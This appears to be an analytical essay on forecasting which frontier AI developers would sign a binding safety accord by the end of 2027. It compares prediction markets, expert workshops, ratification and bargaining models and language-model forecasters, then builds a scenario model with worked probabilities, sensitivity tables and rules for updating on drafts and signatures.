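The events of 2026 have made some of these forecasts hard to judge. The forecast in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027* predates the White House Accord, which the heads of Google and Meta signed in person. It is debatable whether the accord's clause about hacking is a "specific limitation" on autonomy. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* counts an executive order that introduces a new requirement for private companies. Trump's June 2026 order would count if the 30 days of access before release are compulsory, but observers disagree about whether they are.

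Forecasts about outside evaluation have become more pessimistic. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 51% chance that some frontier model would go on sale in 2029 without outside evaluation, and Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* later showed 75%. A single exception, perhaps by a newcomer, would make the answer Yes, so the increase doesn't mean that users expected less testing by the core five.

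Forecasts on different sites can also contradict each other. Manifold users put the chance that the US will require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028 at 49%, while Metaculus users put the chance of mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 at only 34%. Licensing would be the more drastic step and has the earlier deadline, so it should be less likely, unless people expect licences that involve no safety check. Anyone using a platform's figure in a worked forecast should first look for a comparable question elsewhere.

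Another Manifold question, running to the end of 2027, is about a global slowdown in AI development. Two of three conditions must hold for it to resolve yes, and one of them is that three of the top five laboratories voluntarily slow down. Traders therefore can't bet on the laboratories' behavior without also forecasting treaties and regulation.

### A workshop on cooperation

In the spring of 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a more structured approach, called AI Pathways. About 20 people, a mix of subject experts and Metaculus' professional forecasters, met for two days. As Metaculus describes it, they worked in stages:

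1. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. These differed in how fast AI advanced and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed.
2. Experts identified and ranked developments that would lead towards each scenario.
3. The group matched about twenty of the most important developments with government policies or with steps that leading laboratories could take together.
4. Small teams forecast the results.

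Each question received only five or six forecasts on average, and the organisers said the figures had low to moderate resilience. In one comparison, about policies on AI hardware, the median chances that more than ten developers would be near the frontier in 2030 were 51% and 68%, presumably with and without the policies. With so few forecasts behind each median, one participant's change of mind might have removed much of that gap.

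The workshop's most detailed result on cooperation is a story, "Pause Perdures", rather than a probability. In it, criminals use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026, and the United States then leads efforts that produce a treaty banning very large training runs. Cooperation is easier in the story because only three company groups and the American government can build the most advanced models. But governments impose the limit by controlling the chip supply, and the laboratories never sign an accord of their own. The workshop therefore did not forecast which developers would sign or when. Its method would still suit the model question, because a group could forecast whether each developer would sign a mild draft and whether it would sign a demanding one.

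### Models of treaty ratification

Political scientists have a far larger record to work with, since governments have ratified hundreds of treaties. They often use a survival model, which estimates how long each country takes. The hazard rate, here the chance of ratifying per unit of time, depends on the country's characteristics:

hazard = baseline × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a predictor, such as income or the number of neighbours that have already ratified, and each b measures how strongly that predictor speeds up or delays ratification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a baseline hazard of 5% a month and each rival's signature multiplies it by 1.5. The chance that it signs within six months is 26% if no rival has signed and 49% if two have.

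Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker applied this kind of analysis to more than 200 global environmental treaties in *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (2010). Their predictors included income, democracy, trade, membership of international organisations and what other countries had done. International factors generally mattered more than domestic ones. This fits the idea that developers watch one another, although similar countries may also ratify together because they face the same problem.

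Studies like this seldom report how accurately their models would have predicted the dates of ratifications that weren't in the data. They usually aim to identify which factors affect ratification, and a factor can have a clear effect across thousands of observations while barely improving the forecast for one country.

A survival model could in principle predict which AI developers would sign and when, but the data wouldn't support it. The core five have signed 20 times across the voluntary texts and the EU's code, enough for only two predictors under a common rule of thumb of ten events per predictor. Most of the signatures also came in groups on the same day, so they contain little information about timing. Ratification also concerns a treaty that already exists, whereas the accord's existence is the most doubtful part of the model question.

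### A bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades forecasting negotiations with a model that needs only a few numbers for each participant. Experts estimate what outcome each participant wants, how much influence it has, and how much it cares about the issue. The model then simulates rounds in which participants challenge, persuade or give way to one another, until their positions stop changing much.

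Readers can work out the starting point by hand. In this invented example, six parties negotiate over how many days a developer must wait before releasing a model.

| Party | Preferred delay, in days | Influence (0–10) | Interest (0–10) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Google | 10 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| US government | 5 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
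| Meta | 0 | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Weighting each preferred delay by influence multiplied by interest gives an average of 13 days. The weighted median, the position with half the total weight on either side, is 10 days. The full model starts from figures like these and adds the bargaining.

In *Factions and Policon* (1987), an article in the CIA's journal, Stanley Feder reported that forecasts from this family of models had been right about 90% of the time. Critics object that outsiders can't check many of those forecasts, because the clients kept them private, and that most of the accuracy may come from the experts who supply the inputs. The accuracy rate also depends on how specific the predictions were, since "the talks will produce a compromise" is much easier to get right than a number of days. *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König, 2006) tested several bargaining models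 on European legislation. Simple models, in which everyone settles near a weighted average, did at least as well as the more elaborate simulation of challenges.

For an AI accord, a weighted average would forecast the text but not who signs it. This is still useful because the discount for binding terms depends heavily on the draft. A forecaster could estimate the likely delay and then judge which developers would accept it. In the example, Meta wants no delay but would face one of 10 to 13 days, so it would be the most likely to stay out. The method assumes that the parties are already negotiating, and it does not forecast a date.

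### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read thousands of articles and answer far more questions than a group of people could. The Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* describes this and their ability to use more complex models of the world as their main attractions. The evidence on their accuracy comes mainly from benchmarks of unresolved questions, whose answers a model cannot simply remember.

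ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, mixes questions from prediction platforms with automatically written ones about economic, political and other data. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. The best models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so its score is a poor guide to how well current models could forecast.

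It is also an average over many kinds of questions, most of which have more history behind them than an accord does. A model that forecasts next month's inflation well has decades of figures to learn from, but on signatories it would have the same few texts as a human forecaster.

It is hard to test a current model on past accords. If its training data run to 2026, they already include who signed at Seoul. Instructing the model to disregard this doesn't solve the problem, because information about later events may still affect its forecasts. The developers also make the best models, so a forecaster should probably not rely on an OpenAI model alone to predict whether OpenAI will sign.

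Language models may be more helpful with wording the questions. A forecaster can give several models a draft question and a list of awkward events, such as OpenAI's August pause, and see whether they reach the same answer. Manifold has gone further by letting an AI manage a market, *AI Singularity (props)*, which contains the 6% forecast for a US–China agreement. The AI searches the web for relevant news.

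### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can give | Record | Main obstacle for an AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform question with a deadline | A chance by one date | Good scores on events that didn't happen | No open question fits |
| Platform question listing developers | Names and an expected number | A sensible ranking in the evaluation question | It treats each developer separately |
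| Expert workshop | Chances under different policies | Unscored | Five or six forecasts per question |
| Ratification model | Names and dates | Explains past treaties, rarely tested on new ones | About 20 signatures to learn from |
| Bargaining model | The likely content of the text | About 90% claimed, hard to verify | It needs a negotiation in progress |
| Language models | Names, numbers and dates | Behind the best humans in October 2025 | Hard to test on past accords |

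A group of people forecasting each developer by name is the best of these methods for the model question, as long as they have a draft to read. If no draft exists, a weighted average of the parties' positions could supply a provisional one. Language models could search for gaps in the wording. I would not use a ratification model until developers have signed many more texts.

All of these methods suffer from having few forecasters and few resolved cases. The joint-statement question had 59 forecasters on Metaculus after more than two years, and several of the Manifold markets had fewer than a dozen traders. A crowd usually does better than its average member because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors cancel out much less among a dozen people, many of whom can see the current forecast before entering their own.

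Every resolved question on joint statements and pauses also had the answer No. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI companies could have scored perfectly on them by answering 0% every time, but would score 1, the worst possible result, the first time an accord opened.

More questions of this kind wouldn't help much. Suppose the true chance of each event is 5%. A forecaster who always says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.0500 for one who always says 10% and 0.0495 for one who always says 0.5%. The last two scores are almost the same, even though forecasts of 10% and 0.5% imply very different policies for a government deciding whether to draft an accord. It would take roughly 300 independent questions before the forecaster who says 5% could be expected to lead the one who says 10% by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

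Platforms could learn faster by asking about events with less certain outcomes, such as whether each White House signatory hires an external auditor by 31 December 2026 or whether Google joins the Paris Call by mid-2027. Some of these questions would resolve Yes and others No, and each concerns a named developer's willingness to accept an outside check.

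## A worked forecast for five developers

To answer the model question numerically, a forecaster needs the chance that each kind of accord opens in 2027 and the chance that each developer signs each kind. The inputs below are all illustrative assumptions. The evidence supports a plausible range for each input but not an exact value, so readers who disagree with a figure can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

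### Three scenarios

| Scenario, to 31 December 2027 | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| No binding accord opens | 75% |
| A government-backed accord opens | 10% |
| An industry-only accord opens | 15% |

"Government-backed" means the US government supports the text. If both kinds of accord opened in the same year, that year would count as government-backed, since the government-backed text would probably attract more signatures.

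The two accord scenarios add up to 25%, close to the earlier estimate of 24% for an accord opening. But that estimate was for a case with a serious incident. Without one, it was about 14%, so 25% is somewhat optimistic.

Donald Trump is the main reason to keep the government-backed scenario at 10%. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes him as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Without his consent, Congress would therefore struggle to order a code like the EU's or to exempt an accord from competition law. He does sometimes change his mind. His officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. *Trump backs independent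 AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the White House Accord nevertheless endorsed outside auditors.

Britain could also produce a text. Its prime minister wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Companies would then have about a month to sign before the deadline. Few people know what form the compact will take, and the American government resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico. A binding compact that companies could sign without Washington's support would fit neither accord scenario. If such a compact had a 3% chance of happening, and each developer's chance of signing it were halfway between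 its chances in those two scenarios, it would add less than 0.1 to the expected number of signatories, so the model omits it.

The industry-only scenario gets 15% because three of the core five developers have already started work on something similar. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. By September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The developers had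 first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

These plans could easily fail to produce an accord that counts. The voluntary stage wouldn't be binding, and a body closed to Meta and xAI wouldn't be open to all five. If Washington backed the body, as Hassabis originally proposed, it would belong in the government-backed scenario. So the 15% is well below the chance that the three companies set up some kind of organisation.

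### Signing chances

| Developer | Government-backed (assumed) | Industry-only (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 50% |
| Google | 80% | 25% |
| Meta | 60% | 5% |
| xAI | 60% | 10% |

The figures for a government-backed accord are higher than the earlier company estimates, which ranged from 32% for Meta to 69% for Anthropic. The earlier estimates used the central 45% discount for binding terms, but accords that open for signature tend to have mild terms. With a 20% discount, the earlier method gives 3.6 expected signatories, close to the 3.85 assumed here. For an accord without American support, it gives 1.3 with the 45% discount and 1.8 with the 20% discount, compared with 1.6 assumed here.

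Anthropic has asked for more than most drafts would impose. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump's executive order to require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and by November he was proposing that the government be able to block unsafe models. The company's bad relationship with the administration hasn't stopped it from signing. After the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, it still renegotiated its testing agreement in May and signed the Accord in September. OpenAI gets slightly lower figures because its support for binding rules is more recent.

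Google's 25% is the easiest input to dispute, because it is low for a company that is helping to design a standards body. But Hassabis, who proposed the body, gave up running Google's AI work in August, according to The National, so his enthusiasm may be weaker evidence of Google's intentions than it was in July. Google also stayed out of the Paris Call. Raising the figure to 50% would add only 0.04 to the expected number of signatories overall.

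Meta gets 5% because it refused to sign the EU code and dislikes outside control. xAI gets 10% because it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group. Elon Musk called the Hassabis plan "a thoughtful framework overall", but that plan included a role for the US government.

Competition law lowers all the industry-only figures. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. A company defending that case has a reason not to sign a new agreement with its co-defendants. OpenAI seems less worried. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three companies need no antitrust waiver to work together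 on safety.

### The expected number and the overall chances

Adding the signing chances gives the expected number of signatories in each scenario:

government-backed: 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 3.85

industry-only: 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.60

Weighting each by the chance of its scenario gives the overall figure:

0.75 × 0 + 0.10 × 3.85 + 0.15 × 1.60 = 0.625

The same weights give each developer's overall chance. For Anthropic it is 0.10 × 95% + 0.15 × 70% = 20%.

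| Developer | Overall chance | Chance if an accord opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 16.5% | 66% |
| Google | 11.75% | 47% |
| xAI | 7.5% | 30% |
| Meta | 6.75% | 27% |

The last column shows the overall chance divided by 25%, the chance that an accord opens. Its figures are the ones to submit for each developer under the model question.

### Why the signatures aren't independent

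Each developer's overall chance of signing depends on whether an accord opens and whether a government backs it. If none opens, nobody can sign, and if a government-backed one opens, all five developers become much more likely to sign. Multiplying the five overall chances to get the chance that all five sign ignores this shared dependence. The table compares that product with the result from the scenario model, which multiplies the chances within each scenario and then takes the weighted average.

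| Signatories | Government-backed | Industry-only | Scenario model | Overall chances multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 9.6% | 76% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 37% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 39% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.04% | 2.5% | 0.002% |

The last two columns both give an expected 0.625 signatories, but they would lead to very different plans. The scenario model gives a 2.5% probability that all five developers sign, more than 1,000 times the 0.002% from multiplying the individual probabilities. Multiplying also gives a 37% probability of exactly one signatory, compared with 5.6% in the scenario model, because it treats each developer as if it could sign even when there is no accord for the others to sign.

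One developer's signature also shows the dependence. If a forecaster learns only that Meta has signed, the accord is 89% likely to be government-backed, because Meta would rarely sign the other kind. OpenAI's chance of signing then rises from 16.5% to 86%, even though no company influences another in the model.

Within each scenario, the model still assumes that the developers decide independently. If they instead wait for one another to sign, as in the threshold model, totals near zero and five become more likely. In the extreme case, each developer signs only if every more willing developer does. The chance that all five sign a government-backed accord then rises from 25% to 60%, which is the chance that the least willing developers sign. Over all three scenarios, the chance that all five sign rises from 2.5% to 6.75%, and the chance that nobody signs rises from 76% to 80%. The expected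 number of signatories doesn't change.

The truth probably lies between these cases. If free-riding dominated, though, five signatures would be rarer than 2.5%.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below halves and then doubles one input while holding the others fixed. Any change in an accord's chance of opening is offset by an equal and opposite change in the chance of the no-accord scenario. The row for signing chances halves or doubles the odds for all five developers together.

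| Input changed | Expected signatories | Nobody signs | All five sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 76% | 2.5% |
| Government-backed accord opens: 5% or 20% | 0.43 or 1.01 | 81% or 66% | 1.2% or 4.9% |
| Industry-only accord opens: 7.5% or 30% | 0.51 or 0.87 | 83% or 63% | 2.5% either way |
| Odds of signing a government-backed accord | 0.56 or 0.67 | 76% either way | 0.9% or 4.6% |
| Odds of signing an industry-only accord | 0.55 or 0.71 | 79% or 75% | 2.5% either way |

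The expected number of signatories depends most on the chance of a government-backed accord. Moving one percentage point of probability from the no-accord scenario to the government-backed scenario adds 0.0385 expected signatories, while moving it to the industry-only scenario adds 0.016. The chance of an industry-only accord has a slightly larger effect on whether anyone signs, mainly because its starting probability is higher.

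The chance that all five developers sign depends nearly as much on the government-backed signing chances as on the chance of an accord. Replacing those signing chances with the earlier estimates, which used the central discount, lowers the expected number of signatories only from 0.625 to 0.50, but it cuts the chance of five signatures from 2.5% to 0.3% because the five small reductions multiply.

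If the chance of any accord falls to 14% and the proportion of each kind of accord stays the same, the expected number of signatories falls to 0.35 and the chance that nobody signs rises to 87%. Forecasters will therefore usually improve their forecast more by studying the US government's intentions than Mark Zuckerberg's.

### Updating on a draft, a signature or a refusal

A published draft changes the scenario chances first. Suppose that by mid-2027 the US government would have published a draft in 80% of the cases where a government-backed accord goes on to open, and in 10% of all other cases (both figures are invented). If a draft appears, the chance of such an accord becomes:

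(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

The probabilities of the other two scenarios fall proportionally, to 44% for no accord and 9% for an industry-only accord. The expected number of signatories triples to 1.95, even though no one has read the accord's text yet.

Reading the accord's text may change the forecast just as much. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* suggests a quick check of whether the companies say they "will" or "shall" act. Its author negotiated agreements with companies at CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, where the law required such agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the White House Accord, the companies "believe" they "should" adopt controls. A government lawyer would replace those words with "will" or "shall", which the Accord uses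 only for a promise to hold regular meetings.

If a 2027 draft has the same soft verbs or names no one who can enforce it, it isn't a binding accord, and the forecaster should remove most of the increase. If the draft is binding and lets an outsider stop a release, the forecaster should keep the 47% and lower the signing chances. Using the earlier central estimates would reduce the expected number to about 1.4.

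A first signature tends to change the forecast less than the accord's opening for signature does. Suppose an industry-only accord opens and Anthropic signs. The opening alone raises OpenAI's chance of signing from 16.5% to 50%. Anthropic is a close rival, so its signature multiplies OpenAI's odds by 1.5 and brings that chance to 60%, while Meta's rises only from 5% to about 7%. The signature is no reason to raise the chance that the accord is government-backed, because forecasters already know who wrote it.

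Anthropic's refusal would be bigger news, partly because it would be more surprising. If OpenAI's chance is 50% before Anthropic decides and 60% if Anthropic signs, it must be about 27% if Anthropic refuses:

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 27% = 50%

A refusal by Meta would be much weaker evidence about the other developers, since they already know its views on outside control. It would still settle Meta's own answer, so for a government-backed accord the expected number of signatories would fall from 3.85 to 3.25, and five signatures would become very unlikely. If Meta refused before the text was final, the convenor might weaken or abandon the draft, so the forecaster would also have to revise the scenario probabilities.

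### Common errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Reporting the expected number as the most likely one | The forecast is "about one signatory", although exactly one has a chance of under 6% |
| Multiplying the overall chances | Nobody signing (51%) looks less likely than no accord opening (75%) |
| Submitting overall chances to questions that are void without an accord | The five figures add up to 0.625 instead of 2.5 |
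| Counting the chance of an opening twice | Anthropic's overall chance is 5%, and the five chances no longer add up to the expected number |
| Exaggerating how closely the developers follow one another | The chance that all five sign is above 6.75%, Meta's own overall chance |
| Updating in only one direction | OpenAI's chance rises if Anthropic signs but stays the same if Anthropic refuses |
| Ignoring the passage of time | The chance of an accord in 2027 is still 25% in July, with no draft in sight |

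The most likely number of signatories is zero, at 76%. If an accord opens, the most likely number is two, at 26%, and the expected number is 2.5, which is not a possible count. A forecaster asked for the number of signatories should therefore give the whole distribution.

Forecasters who answer a conditional question with an overall chance can expect a much worse score. If Anthropic's chance of signing an open accord is 80%, submitting 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while submitting an overall chance of 20% gives 0.52.

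How much to lower a forecast as time passes depends on when an accord is likely to open. If an accord that had not yet opened were equally likely to open in each month of 2027, a 25% chance in January would fall to about 13% by 1 July if none had opened. The Manchester summit is a reason to lower the forecast more slowly, provided the compact is still on course to produce a text that companies can sign and the US government supports.
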